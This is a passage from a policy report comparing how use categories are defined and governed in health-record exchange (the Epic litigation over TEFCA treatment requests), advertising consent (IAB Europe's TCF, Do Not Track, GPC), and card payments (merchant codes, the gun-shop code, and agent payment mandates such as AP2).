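Particle had sued Epic in September 2024, shortly before that decision. In September 2025 the judge dismissed five of the nine claims, including conspiracy and defamation, MedTech Dive reported. Three monopoly claims survived, along with a claim that Epic interfered with a contract. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward* that Epic emphasized the judge's remark that Carequality's corrective plan for Particle was "entirely reasonable".

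The ruling didn't decide whether Epic had broken the law. Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) describes the next stage as a limited exchange of evidence about whether the two products compete in a separate market. If the judge finds that they do, the court will turn to Epic's conduct and the reasons for it.

### Epic and Health Gorilla

In January 2026 Epic, three health systems and the software provider OCHIN sued Health Gorilla, which runs a TEFCA network, and several of its customers. According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs accuse the customers of taking nearly 300,000 patient records by pretending to treat people, then profiting from the records, including by marketing them to lawyers. The plaintiffs say some of the companies used fake provider numbers and websites and added useless documents to patients' files to appear to be providing care.

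Some of the evidence comes from traffic patterns. RavillaMed, which describes itself as a chronic care company, allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 that October, but sent back far fewer than a clinic normally would. This pattern can make it unlikely that the records were used for treatment, but it doesn't show what they were used for. It is also weaker evidence against a company that reviews charts and rarely creates new ones.

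The plaintiffs also say that companies caught misusing the exchange reappear under new names. In one example reported by Healthcare Dive, Carequality banned Integritort, a Particle customer, for a year in October 2024. The complaint alleges that a company co-founded by Integritort's former chief executive began taking records through Health Gorilla that same month.

Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing and says it suspended the connections as soon as Epic raised its concerns. In February 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. Keeler (2026), in *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, outlines its main arguments:

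- Epic had to go through Carequality's dispute process first. The only exception is for a member that seeks an immediate court order to prevent irreparable harm.
- The complaint doesn't identify any false statement by Health Gorilla.
- At most, it shows that Health Gorilla should have known about the fraud.
- Epic's losses are the costs of an investigation it chose to carry out.

Keeler considers the argument about the dispute process especially strong. In practice, though, Carequality can ban a company but may not be able to stop its owners from starting another.

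One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, settled in March 2026. In a proposed judgment, it admitted that the chronic care it had planned to provide "did not happen" and that its business consisted of summarizing records and supplying them to law firms. It also said it had believed that Health Gorilla knew what GuardDog was doing. If the judge approves the judgment, GuardDog will have to delete the records and stay out of both frameworks permanently.

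Days later, GuardDog and Health Gorilla issued a joint press release in which GuardDog's co-owner said its services had been for treatment after all and that the patients had signed authorizations. Health Gorilla said it had recordings of 21 meetings in which GuardDog described its work as treatment. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. A patient can authorize a law firm to get a medical record, but that doesn't mean the firm is requesting it for treatment.

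In June 2026 Epic dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that SelfRx says it doesn't know who took them. If that is true, the exchange failed to establish who was requesting the records, as well as why. The claims against Health Gorilla remained, and Epic was still seeking a jury trial.

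### A rival as the enforcer

Particle Health (2024) accuses Epic of abusing Carequality's dispute process to slow a competitor's growth. Health Gorilla says Epic uses lawsuits to deter competitors and customers from adopting new ways to share data. In December 2025, Texas also sued Epic, accusing it of monopolizing the market for health record software (Landi, 2025).

Epic has a conflict of interest. It sells the software that stores the records, competes for insurers' business and runs its own TEFCA network. If it can persuade others that a competitor's customers aren't providing treatment, those customers lose access to records they can't easily get elsewhere.

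Epic replies that false declarations expose patients, who usually don't know that a stranger has requested their chart. PYMNTS quotes Epic calling Particle's suit an attempt "to distract from the public reckoning" over customers that violated patients' privacy. Carequality's findings and GuardDog's admission support Epic's concern. Epic was right about two of the three customers in the Particle dispute, and Particle's own checks had missed the problem.

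But those findings don't justify everything Epic did. Carequality examined three customers, while Epic cut off 34. Particle says most of the 34 were ordinary health care providers or technology companies. Epic also judged them without clear criteria for what counted as treatment. Even a company that is right about some false declarations can benefit from a vague category, because it can make the same accusation against customers who did nothing wrong.

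### A revised definition and new vetting

TEFCA had tried to limit this problem from the start. The Sequoia Project (2024) created `T-TRTMNT` as the code that requires a response and made the category "intentionally narrow". Only listed types of provider, such as hospitals, pharmacies and laboratories, could use it. In late 2025 a group of TEFCA members and outside experts began revising the rules, and the new ones took effect in August 2026.

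The revision expanded who can use the code but added limits on when. Any health care provider covered by HIPAA can now apply. The Sequoia Project (2026) reasoned that all such providers are "equally accountable under the law". A clinic that takes only cash and never bills electronically usually falls outside HIPAA, so it has to use `T-TREAT`, which hospitals may not answer.

The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Implementation* (2026) requires each request to relate to a documented clinical event for that patient, such as an appointment, a referral or a prescription. In most cases the patient must have chosen the provider, or a contract must make the provider responsible for the patient's care. Providers can't send rapid requests about many patients without a clinical event for each one, and they can't use the code to prepare research. Insurers can't send these requests on a provider's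 behalf.

The draft the Sequoia Project published in May 2026 would have been easier to exploit. One of its examples of a clinical event was a chart note that someone had reviewed the records obtained through the request and acted on them, so a company could have requested a chart first and then created the event that justified the request. The final version dropped that example and added the condition about the patient's relationship with the provider.

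The Sequoia Project's *Exchange Purpose (XP) Vetting Process* (2026) sets out how a provider qualifies for the code:

1. The provider's network submits its name, address, website, provider number and evidence that it is a health care provider covered by HIPAA. If the requests will come from something other than a health record system, the network must also describe what triggers them.
2. Other networks have at least five business days to object. A single objection pauses the application.
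3. If the networks can't resolve the objection, the applicant's network can call a vote. The vote settles the matter only if it is unanimous, and both the objector and the applicant's network can take part.
4. If the vote is split, the applicant's network can ask ONC to decide. ONC has 15 business days but can extend the deadline as often as it likes.

Under these rules, a rival such as Epic, acting alone, can delay an applicant but can't exclude it. Delay may still hurt a young company whose customers are waiting for records. The rules also limit the grounds for objecting. A network normally can't block an applicant for providing little treatment, combining treatment with other business or never seeing patients in person.

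An applicant's plan to put the records to a secondary use is also not normally grounds for objection. This protects legitimate businesses, such as a clinic that also analyzes data, but a company could treat a few patients, pass the vetting and then sell what it collects. HIPAA or TEFCA's other rules might forbid the sale, but someone would have to discover it before those rules could be enforced. This raises Nissenbaum's concern about rules that cover who receives information but not how they use it.

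From January 2027, an applicant must show that it carried out a standard insurance or pharmacy transaction within the previous 90 days. Until then, a listing in a Medicare directory is enough, but other networks get at least 40 business days to object. A company like GuardDog, which admitted that its planned care never took place, could not honestly have submitted claims for that care. It might still have qualified, because asking an insurer whether someone has coverage counts as a transaction, and a company can do that without treating anyone.

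## Advertising consent, where an industry body lists the purposes

European websites use banners to ask visitors for consent to use their data for advertising, whereas patients rarely hear about a hospital's decision to answer a records request. Many of these banners take their categories from the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a voluntary standard managed by IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising. Visitors choose from a list of purposes written by the industry that wants their data.

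IAB Europe began work on the framework in 2017, ahead of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. By October 2020, hundreds of thousands of sites and more than 600 advertising companies used it, according to W3C's *TCF minutes* (2020).

### Eleven purposes and some extras

IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework Policies* (2025) divides the uses of data into four groups:

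| Group | What it covers | The user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 11 purposes | storing information on a device, choosing ads and content, building and using profiles, measuring results, studying audiences, improving services | consent or object |
| 3 special purposes | security and fraud prevention, delivering ads and content, saving privacy choices | none |
| 3 features | combining data from other sources, linking a person's devices, recognizing a device from what it sends automatically | no separate choice |
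| 2 special features | precise location, actively scanning a device to identify it | opt in |

Companies need consent for five of the purposes, which are storing information on a device and the four that involve profiles. For the other six they can instead claim a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets them use the data unless the person objects.

Purpose 3, "Create profiles for personalised advertising", lets companies record what you read and what you enter in forms, combine it with what they know about you from elsewhere, and guess your interests. They may keep the result so that they or others can choose ads for you later. In one official example, an agency with clients such as high-end supermarkets builds profiles of couples who are probably wealthy and have a new baby.

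Purpose 10, "Develop and improve services", lets companies improve their products or invent new ones by studying how you use a site. Under the guidance for companies, this includes the "creation of new models and algorithms through machine learning". The standard explanation for users doesn't mention machine learning, and its two examples involve fitting ads to phones and to new kinds of device. A user who would accept fitting ads to devices but not machine learning has to accept or refuse both.

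### From the banner to the ad auction

Suppose someone opens a news site that sells advertising space by auction. The choice travels like this:

1. The site has already picked a consent management platform, which is the software behind the banner, and a set of advertising companies, which the framework calls vendors. Each vendor has declared its purposes on a public list.
2. The banner shows the purposes, often combined into bundles called stacks. One stack, "Personalised advertising", combines three purposes. A second screen normally lets the user decide on each purpose and each vendor, with every consent switch off at first.
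3. The platform encodes the answers in a TC String, a short line of characters, and usually saves it in a cookie.
4. When the page has an ad slot to fill, software on the page reads the string and includes it in a request for bids, which goes out to many companies within a fraction of a second.
5. Each company must check the string before using the data, and must pass the string on unchanged. A company that can't read it must assume that it has no permission.

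The string is an instruction that a company can ignore. A bid request often carries data about the user along with the string, so the company may already have the data it wants. IAB Europe can suspend participants that break the rules.

The string has a yes-or-no value for each purpose and another for each vendor, so the consent covers every pairing of an accepted purpose with an accepted vendor, as long as the vendor has declared that purpose. Say a user wants company A only to measure ads and company B only to build a profile, and both companies have declared both purposes. The user must accept both purposes and both vendors, which also allows A to build a profile and B to measure ads. Structured OAuth requests have the same problem when one object lists several values, but an agent can avoid it by sending a separate object for each use. TCF users don't have that option because they can't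 send two strings.

The website can make the distinction, however. IAB Europe requires consent platforms to apply a publisher's restrictions on which purposes each vendor may pursue.

Several other ordinary wishes have no place in the list either:

| What a user might want | What the framework offers |
|---|---|
| Choose ads by the article I'm reading, but ignore my location | one purpose covers both, though precise location needs an opt-in |
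| Build a profile, but leave out anything I read about divorce | no categories for subjects |
| Keep my profile for a week | each vendor states how long it keeps data, and the user can't change it |
| Personalize ads on my phone, but don't connect it to my laptop | no separate choice about linking devices |

Sometimes a user has even fewer options, because a site can leave out the individual switches if it offers another way to get access without consenting, such as a paid subscription.

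### Who votes

The TCF Steering Group is the main decision-making body. IAB Europe's *TCF Steering Group & Working Groups Vademecum* (2024) gives votes only to IAB Europe's corporate members, and divides them into advertisers and their buying agents, media owners, and technology companies. Each group has a third of the total vote, regardless of size. A motion needs more than half of the votes cast, and it fails if more than two-thirds of any one group opposes it.

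For example, in a steering group with 4 advertisers, 10 media owners and 40 technology companies, each advertiser would have about 8.3% of the vote, each media owner 3.3% and each technology company 0.8%. If every advertiser and technology company backed a proposal, it would have 66.7% of the vote, but seven media owners could still block it. These rules protect each of the three industry groups from the other two, but users have no group.

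Companies choose their own group, but other members can challenge the choice. A separate Governance Board checks that the steering group follows its procedures. Of the 14 members that IAB Europe (2026) announced in July, four represent advertisers and their buying agents. They work for the advertising groups WPP and Publicis, the advertising technology company Criteo, and the data company Sirdata. None works for a company that mainly buys ads to sell its own goods. The board also has up to eight observer seats, which IAB Europe's *TCF Governance* reserves for national advertising associations and EU industry organizations.

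Regulators and the public can influence the list without voting on it. One working group gathers comments from data protection authorities. PPC Land's *IAB Europe updates TCF consent rules for multi-device fingerprinting and CTV* (2026) reports a 30-day public comment period on this year's changes.

### How the list has changed

The first version, in 2018, had five purposes. Version 2.0 had ten in 2019, and version 2.2 added an eleventh in 2023. The 2023 revision also stopped companies from relying on legitimate interest to build or use profiles. Reed Smith's *TCF 2.2 has arrived* notes that banners had to start showing the number of vendors on the first screen, and that companies had to disclose how long they would keep data for each purpose.

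Before version 2.3, a vendor couldn't always tell from the string whether the banner had shown its name to the user, as IAB Europe's *All You Need to Know About the Transition to TCF v2.3* (2025) explains. This mattered most for special purposes, since the user makes no choice about them and a missing consent could mean either that the user refused or that the banner never showed the vendor. Version 2.3 requires the string to list the vendors that the banner disclosed. Consent platforms and vendors had until February 28, 2026 to comply.

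The latest revision covers consent that applies across several devices and requires a clearer explanation of features, but does not change the eleven purposes. IAB Europe's *TCF Policies v5.0.b and Specifications v2.4* (2026) gave consent platforms until October 23, 2026 to add the new text on websites and until February 23, 2027 in mobile apps and on connected televisions. Users will therefore learn more about device linking but will still have no setting to control it.

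### Recorded choices and real ones

A well-designed list of purposes is little use if the consent string a site stores doesn't match what the user chose. Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos looked for such mismatches in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020). They crawled 28,257 European websites, found 1,426 with TCF banners, and compared the consent each site stored with the choice the visitor had made.

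On 141 of the 1,426 sites, or about 10%, the string recorded consent before the visitor had made any choice. The researchers then tested 560 sites more closely, including by refusing consent. Of these, 236 had options preselected in favor of consent, and 27 stored consent after an explicit refusal. Overall, 54% of the 560 had at least one suspected violation.

Only about 5% of the sites tested recorded consent when the visitor had refused. Far more sites preselected options, and on those sites the string could accurately record a click that the visitor hadn't thought about. The study covered the framework's first version, so its percentages may not hold for current banners. It also didn't establish what advertising companies did after receiving the strings, so it would not have detected a company that ignored a correctly recorded refusal.

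### Four years in court

The legal dispute has mostly been about IAB Europe's responsibility for a system in which other companies handle the data. Under the GDPR, a controller is a party that decides why and how personal data is processed. Joint controllers make those decisions together and share the legal duties.

In February 2022, acting on complaints from privacy campaigners and researchers, the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to produce a plan for fixing the framework. Pinsent Masons lists failings in the legal basis for processing, how specific the information for users was, and users' ability to exercise their rights. The regulator treated IAB Europe as a controller for both the string and later processing in ad auctions. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European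 Union (CJEU). In January 2023, while that case was pending, the regulator approved IAB Europe's plan.

In March 2024, the CJEU held in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* that a TC String is personal data if someone can, by reasonable means, connect it with an identifier such as an IP address and so identify the user. This applies even though IAB Europe can't make the connection without outside help. The court also held that a trade body like IAB Europe is a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and determines, together with its members, why and how the processing takes place. It isn't automatically a joint controller for what websites and other companies do afterwards to target ads.

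**May 2025.** The Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but then decided the case itself and kept the fine. IAB Europe (2025) emphasized the annulment and the limits on its responsibility. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) emphasized that the court had endorsed its reasoning and confirmed the infringements. Both descriptions are accurate. The court's findings on responsibility were narrower than the regulator's:

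| Processing | Is IAB Europe a joint controller? |
|---|---|
| Recording and sharing users' preferences in the TC String | yes, with the framework's participants |
| Processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, the technical protocol for ad auctions | no |
| Later use of the preferences by others to target ads | not automatically; only if IAB Europe also helps decide why and how |

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, where one of the complainants worked, quotes the court's reasoning in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025*. The judges treated offering or requiring a standard for GDPR compliance as a purpose of processing in its own right. IAB Europe had argued that it only supplied a standard, but the court counted that as part of the processing.

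In January 2026, the Market Court annulled the regulator's approval of the plan. Some of the measures were based on the assumption that IAB Europe was also responsible for later processing, and the regulator had approved them without giving IAB Europe a chance to comment. IAB Europe (2026) says the regulator must now make a new decision that reflects the narrower responsibility. The court rejected an appeal by the complainants, who argued that they should have had a part in the procedure.

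The litigation concerned version 2.0, so it didn't settle whether the current purposes and explanations are specific enough. It did establish that an organization that defines categories can owe legal duties to people whose data it never sees. If a standards body for AI agents also prescribed how to store and share each user's permissions, European regulators could try the same argument against it.

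### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, had already tried a more open process. In 2011 it set up a working group on Do Not Track, a browser setting that sends every website a one-character request not to track the user. The participants included browser makers, advertising companies, publishers, academics, privacy advocates, and people from American and European regulators.

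The signal was easy to build, but the group couldn't agree on what a website had to do when it received the signal. Suppose a person reads about hiking boots on a news site, and an advertising company records the visit. Privacy advocates wanted the company to collect and keep much less data. Advertising groups wanted to stop targeting ads at that person but keep collecting data for purposes such as market research and product development. In the advocates' view, companies would then still be tracking people who had turned on Do Not Track.

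The participants also disagreed about who had to make the choice. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would have the setting on by default. Advertising companies objected that a default didn't express the user's wishes, and some said they would ignore it. The objection has some merit, since TCF's own rules don't let a platform treat silence as consent. But those rules protect the privacy of users who haven't made a choice, whereas the companies wanted to be allowed to track them.

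In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected a proposal from the advertising industry, and in September the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of trade associations, left the group. The remaining members eventually published *Tracking Preference Expression* (2019), which defines tracking as collecting data about a particular user's activity across multiple contexts, and keeping, using or sharing the results outside the context where the activity took place. Websites controlled by the same party count as one context. A company that owned both a news site and a health site could therefore combine a reader's visits without this counting as tracking, although Nissenbaum's theory would treat news and health as separate settings.

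By then the definition had little practical effect, because few companies had agreed to honor the signal and no American law required them to. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 for lack of adoption.

### Global Privacy Control

In October 2020 a group of publishers, browser makers and privacy organizations introduced a very similar signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC), which is also a single character that a browser sends to each site. By then, however, California law gave residents the right to tell a business not to sell their data, and the state's regulations required businesses to accept such a request from a browser setting.

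The law also defined a sale, which in California includes giving personal data to another company in return for money or anything else of value. In 2022 the state's attorney general accused the cosmetics retailer Sephora of selling data by letting other companies track its customers in exchange for advertising and analytics services, and of ignoring GPC signals. Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle. Under Do Not Track, a company in that position could have replied that it didn't consider this to be tracking.

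California later extended the right to cover sharing data for ads based on a person's activity across different businesses. Colorado has required companies to honor GPC since July 2024, for both sales and targeted advertising. The same signal can therefore have different legal effects in two states and none in many other places. A law passed in 2025 will require browsers to offer California users such a setting from January 2027.

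GPC gives users less detailed choices than the TCF does. They can't use it to accept ad measurement while refusing profiles, and it generally doesn't restrict what a site does with its own visitors' data. But users can set it once instead of answering a banner on every site.

### Is this standards capture?

The industry's case for the TCF starts with the number of companies involved. If 600 vendors had to agree on definitions with each of the 120 consent platforms that existed in 2020, they would need 72,000 agreements, whereas a common list lets all 720 companies adopt one set. Users also see the same wording on different sites, and official translations keep it consistent across languages. In Digiday's *‘It was surprising’*, IAB Europe's chief executive, Townsend Feehan, argued that the framework is the best way to give people the information the GDPR requires, and that publishers can work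 with as few vendors as they like. Feehan also suggested that some critics attack the framework to promote other ways of targeting ads.

The argument for a common list is convincing, but it isn't a reason for only the industry to vote on what goes into it. IAB Europe's members plainly control the standard, within limits set by the law, and they benefit from a shared way to seek permission for what they already do. The case for standards capture also requires showing that this control harms users, which is harder.

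The lack of a separate choice for each purpose and vendor is weak evidence. With 600 vendors and eleven purposes, users would face 6,600 switches, and hardly anyone would use them. The lack of a switch for device linking is better evidence, because adding one would create little clutter and the framework already has similar switches for precise location and device scanning. Its absence helps companies that want to track people from phone to laptop. On this point the TCF fits the definition, though the harm is limited because a user who refuses all eleven purposes also refuses most of what the linking is for.

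Some publishers think other companies in the industry have captured the framework. Publishers must ask for consent and then pass the result to intermediaries, and Digiday reported that many believed version 2.0 favored advertising technology companies, including Google. Digiday's *IAB Europe plans independent board to govern GDPR framework* described an early response, a proposal for a "free-standing entity" that no group would dominate. The equal voting shares and the veto partly achieve that aim. But the present Governance Board is less independent than the proposal implied, because its members come from the steering group it oversees.

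Do Not Track doesn't fit the definition, since no group controlled the standard. The advertising industry still benefited from the failure, because companies could carry on as before. An open process is vulnerable when one side prefers no standard and faces no consequences if talks collapse. GPC avoided this because companies couldn't escape California's definition by leaving the talks. But legislators and regulators had to write that definition, and privacy groups and businesses lobby them too.

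AI agents could weaken the industry's practical argument for a short list. Users won't set 6,600 switches by hand, but an agent could set them from a few instructions, such as "measure ads if you like, but don't build a profile of me". The string would need room for a separate answer for each purpose with each vendor, and the companies that vote on the framework would have to add it.

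## Payment limits, where card networks classify the recipient

People can see the categories in an advertising banner, but they rarely see the category attached to a card payment, which describes the business receiving the money. Every business that takes cards has a merchant category code, a four-digit number for its line of trade. Banks and employers have long used these codes to limit what a card can buy, and some companies now use them to limit AI agents. The newest payment schemes for agents mostly rely on lists of named merchants instead.

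### From a shop's code to a declined card

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains the codes in ISO 18245, which classifies merchants by type of business. The standard leaves it to others to decide when to use the codes (ISO, 2023). Visa and Mastercard require them on card payments and publish their own manuals on which businesses belong under each code.

A shop gets its code from its acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles its card sales. The acquirer normally picks the code for the shop's largest line of business, such as 5411 for a supermarket or 5941 for a sporting goods shop. The fees on a card payment depend partly on the code, so a shop may have reason to prefer one with lower fees, much as a physician may prefer a procedure code that pays more.

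Limits on a card work like this:

1. The cardholder, or an employer that provides the card, tells the issuer (the bank behind the card) which codes to allow or block.
2. When someone uses the card, the acquirer sends a request containing the amount, the shop's name and its code.
3. The card network passes the request to the issuer.
4. The issuer compares the code with its rules and approves or declines the payment.

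The request normally includes the total but no list of items, so the issuer can judge the shop but not the shopping.

### An agent that may only buy groceries

Suppose the owner of the small firm gives an agent a card to stock the office kitchen, and the issuer allows only code 5411, for grocery stores and supermarkets. The agent then attempts five purchases:

| Purchase | Shop's code | Issuer's decision | What the owner wants |
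|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and milk from a supermarket | 5411 | approve | approve |
| A gift card from the same supermarket | 5411 | approve | decline |
| Coffee and milk from a warehouse club | 5300 | decline | approve |
| Fruit from a grocer miscoded as a restaurant | 5812 | decline | approve |
| Headphones from an electronics shop miscoded as a grocer | 5411 | approve | decline |

Only the last two errors come from a wrong code. The supermarket and the warehouse club have the right codes, but each sells many kinds of goods. The gift card is the most worrying case because an attacker who tricks the agent into buying one can spend the grocery money anywhere the card works. The owner could add the warehouse club's code, 5300, to the list so the agent can buy coffee there, but the agent could then buy televisions and tires there too.

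The owner can't correct the grocer's wrong code, because only the acquirer can change it and the acquirer works for the grocer. The issuer may be willing to make an exception for that grocer.

Some American health spending cards avoid these errors by checking the products. Participating shops mark which items count as medical, and the checkout software calculates how much of the basket the card can pay for. An industry group still has to define the category by maintaining the list of eligible products, and the method works only in shops that have installed the software.

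Ramp, which provides company cards, already uses merchant codes to restrict what agents can buy. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists the categories in which its agent cards don't work, including pharmacies, cigar stores, digital games and telemarketing. The pharmacy rule stops an agent from buying shampoo at a pharmacy but doesn't stop it from buying cold medicine at a supermarket.

### The code for gun shops

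Until 2022, gun shops had no code of their own. Many shared a "miscellaneous" code with map stores, magic shops and places that mostly sell ice, as Marketplace (2022) noted. Others came under sporting goods.

In July 2021 Amalgamated Bank asked ISO for a code for shops that specialize in guns and ammunition. The request went to a committee that ISO (2003) had set up to consider new codes. A document from the Office of Senator Warren lists some of the committee's criteria. A proposal had to describe a type of business, businesses of that type had to sell at least $10 million a year in total, and the addition needed "sufficient justification".

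The sales threshold can't have been much of an obstacle for American gun shops, so the argument was mostly about justification. The ISO committee refused the code in October 2021 and again in February 2022. In a letter to the bank, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2022) quoted one of ISO's reasons, that the code would miss "the sales at sporting goods stores".

Visa, Mastercard and American Express had representatives on the committee. CBS News' *This bank wants to track suspect credit card sales of guns* describes documents showing that employees of all three pushed back on the application. The companies that would have to implement the code therefore had a say in whether it was created.

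Amalgamated applied again in June 2022. This time the committee couldn't reach a decision, so the question went to the ISO leadership responsible for retail financial services, according to Bittenbender's *Gun, ammunition purchases by credit card will be coded*. ISO approved the code, 5723, that September. A few months later, ISO (2023) published an edition of the standard that made a new agency responsible for maintaining the codes.

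American banks must by law report suspicious activity, and Amalgamated Bank (2022) argued that the code would help them do so without impeding legal sales. Supporters pointed to mass shootings in which the killer had bought weapons and ammunition on credit. The New York City Comptroller and trustees of the city's pension funds urged the networks to adopt the code. Three of those funds owned about $804 million of shares in American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

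The House Republicans replied that banks should choose customers by "objective, risk-based metrics" and that the existing codes were accurate. Gun industry representatives feared that the real aim was to stop people from buying guns with credit cards. Gun owners also worried that the payment records would amount to a list of who owns guns.

Both sides may have overestimated how much the code reveals. A $1,500 payment to a gun shop could be for a rifle, a safe or lessons, and a rifle from a general sporting goods store doesn't appear under the code. American Banker's *Merchant code for firearms sales gets a green light* reports that observers doubted the code would identify individual weapon purchases. A bank could still notice a customer who spends heavily at six gun shops in a week, but mass shootings are so rare that nearly everyone it flagged would be a lawful buyer.

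### A pause and opposing state laws

The networks first said they would adopt the code. Two dozen Republican attorneys general objected, and legislators in several states introduced bills to restrict it. In March 2023 Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover paused their work, citing those bills.

California then passed a law that required networks to make the code available by July 2024 and acquirers to assign it to gun shops by May 2025. Colorado and New York passed similar laws in 2024. More than a dozen other states, including Florida and Texas, forbid companies to assign the code to gun shops or restrict how they can use it. A violation in Florida can cost a company up to $10,000.

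The card networks resumed work on code 5723, the separate code for gun shops, to comply with California's law. A gun shop in Los Angeles should therefore have the code, while an identical shop in Miami should not, and a national payment company has to follow both rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress reintroduced a bill that would ban the code nationwide.

The dispute began before any bank had used the code to report a customer or block a sale. The code lets a bank flag payments to gun shops with a rule containing one number, instead of compiling and updating a list of thousands of shops. An investigator can also ask for every payment with that number, including payments made years earlier. Opponents therefore had reason to object early, even though supporters were only asking for a label.

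However, leaving the code out gives limited protection. In January 2024 Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, published a letter about slides that a US Treasury unit had circulated to banks. The slides suggested searching for possible attackers using existing codes, such as the one for sporting goods, and store names, such as Cabela's. Leaving the code out also makes it harder for parents and employers to set their own limits, because they can keep a card or an agent out of gun shops with a single rule only if those shops have their own code.

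### Limits in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A bank can't tell from a merchant code whether an agent is buying what its user asked for. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of this through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers the order and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

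A user who is present can simply approve the final order. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, such as shoes when the price drops below $100, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out these steps:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates containing the user's limits.
2. A trusted screen shows the limits to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This screen can't rely on a language model.
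3. The agent finds an order, and the merchant signs a copy of it.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact order and payment.
5. The merchant checks the order against the user's limits on merchants and products. The company that supplies the card details, and sometimes the card network, checks the payment limits.

The checks must also run in ordinary code, so an agent can't talk its way past a limit. The available limits appear in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

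| Limit | What the user can approve | Who defines the possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | a list of merchants, each with an identifier, a name and optionally a website | no shared list; each mandate names its own merchants |
| Product | a list of acceptable items and a quantity | usually the merchant, through its stock numbers |
| Amount | a minimum and maximum per payment, and a total budget | the user sets the numbers; ISO defines the currency codes |
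| Time | a range of payment dates, an expiry time, and how often the agent may pay | AP2 offers seven frequencies, from "on demand" to "annually" |

None of these fields accepts a merchant category code, so the owner can't limit the agent to "grocery stores". The owner can instead approve a list of named grocers, which could include the warehouse club and the miscoded grocer from the earlier example. A structured OAuth payment request can also name a payee, but AP2's open mandates let the agent choose among several merchants and products.

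A list of merchants won't include a grocer that opens next week. The agent also drafts the list. If the owner asks for "any grocery store nearby", the agent decides which shops count, and the owner has to spot any mistakes on the approval screen.

The product limit could keep out gift cards, but it is strict. In AP2's example, the user approves one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order for the red shoes and the socks passes, but an order for the shoes alone fails. The limit also has no field for product type, so the owner can't approve "any ground coffee under $15" without listing particular items. Two shops may have different stock numbers for the same coffee.

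The merchant checks the product limit, even though it profits from the sale. If the merchant ignores the limit, the signed mandate should help the user in a dispute, but AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others.

AP2's sample for an earlier format contains the plain-language request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" and a field requiring the purchase to be refundable. Software can't reliably check whether shoes are cool, so moving to item numbers makes sense. But version 0.2 has no standard limit for refundability, which would matter to someone sending an agent to book flights.

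Anyone can define a new type of limit in AP2 by giving it a name, a format and a method of checking it. Someone could therefore add a limit based on merchant codes, but it would work only with companies whose software supports it. Existing fields can also be misread. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and a program that read this as cents would cap the purchase at about a dollar.

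### Mastercard's and Visa's schemes

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is compatible with AP2. A user's device signs the limits, which last between 24 hours and 30 days when the agent acts alone. The agent then signs the final purchase, and that signature is valid for about five minutes. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), software can enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, and a user can also approve particular items. Product names, brands, colors and sizes only provide context, so an agent told to buy a blue racket could buy a red one without breaking an enforceable limit, unless the user had approved the blue racket's item number.

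The scheme's published types of limit closely match AP2's and don't include merchant category. Mastercard maintains the specification, though other companies can propose changes. Mastercard plans to connect it with Agent Pay, its service for payments by agents.

Visa Intelligent Commerce, announced in April 2025, lets users set a spending limit and other conditions for an agent. Visa defines the format of these instructions and can compare them with the payment the agent attempts. Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants recognize approved agents but doesn't limit what those agents buy.

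When an agent pays by card under any of these schemes, the payment still carries the shop's merchant code, so an issuer can block gambling sites even if a user's mandate permits one. Visa already offers issuers a control service that groups merchant codes into broader types, such as gambling and alcohol, which cardholders can block. Such blocking is probably the best use of the codes for agents, because a wrong code does less damage when the mandate also limits the merchant and the amount.

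### The FIDO Alliance and EMVCo

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its work on replacing passwords, announced in April 2026 that it would build on AP2 and Verifiable Intent to develop a shared standard (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Kaushik, its chief technology officer, describes AP2 as defining and communicating the user's consent, and Verifiable Intent as providing evidence of it.

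The FIDO Alliance says members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group. They know how card payments and disputes work, and a standard they didn't support would be of little use to people paying by card. But their companies also have an interest in what the standard leaves out. The networks learned from the gun-shop dispute that a new merchant category can bring demands from both sides, so they may prefer lists of named merchants even where users would find categories easier.

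Participation is open to FIDO's members, according to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. A consumer group that wanted a limit for refundable purchases or for particular types of product would have to join FIDO or persuade a member to propose it.

A bank or merchant that receives a card payment today doesn't routinely learn what the customer allowed an agent to do. EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, has published a draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the companies involved in a payment a way to get that information. More detailed records could make disputes faster to settle, but they could also reveal more about a customer than a merchant code does, especially if they include the customer's instructions. AP2 is designed to limit this by having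 the agent disclose only the parts of a mandate that each company needs to check.
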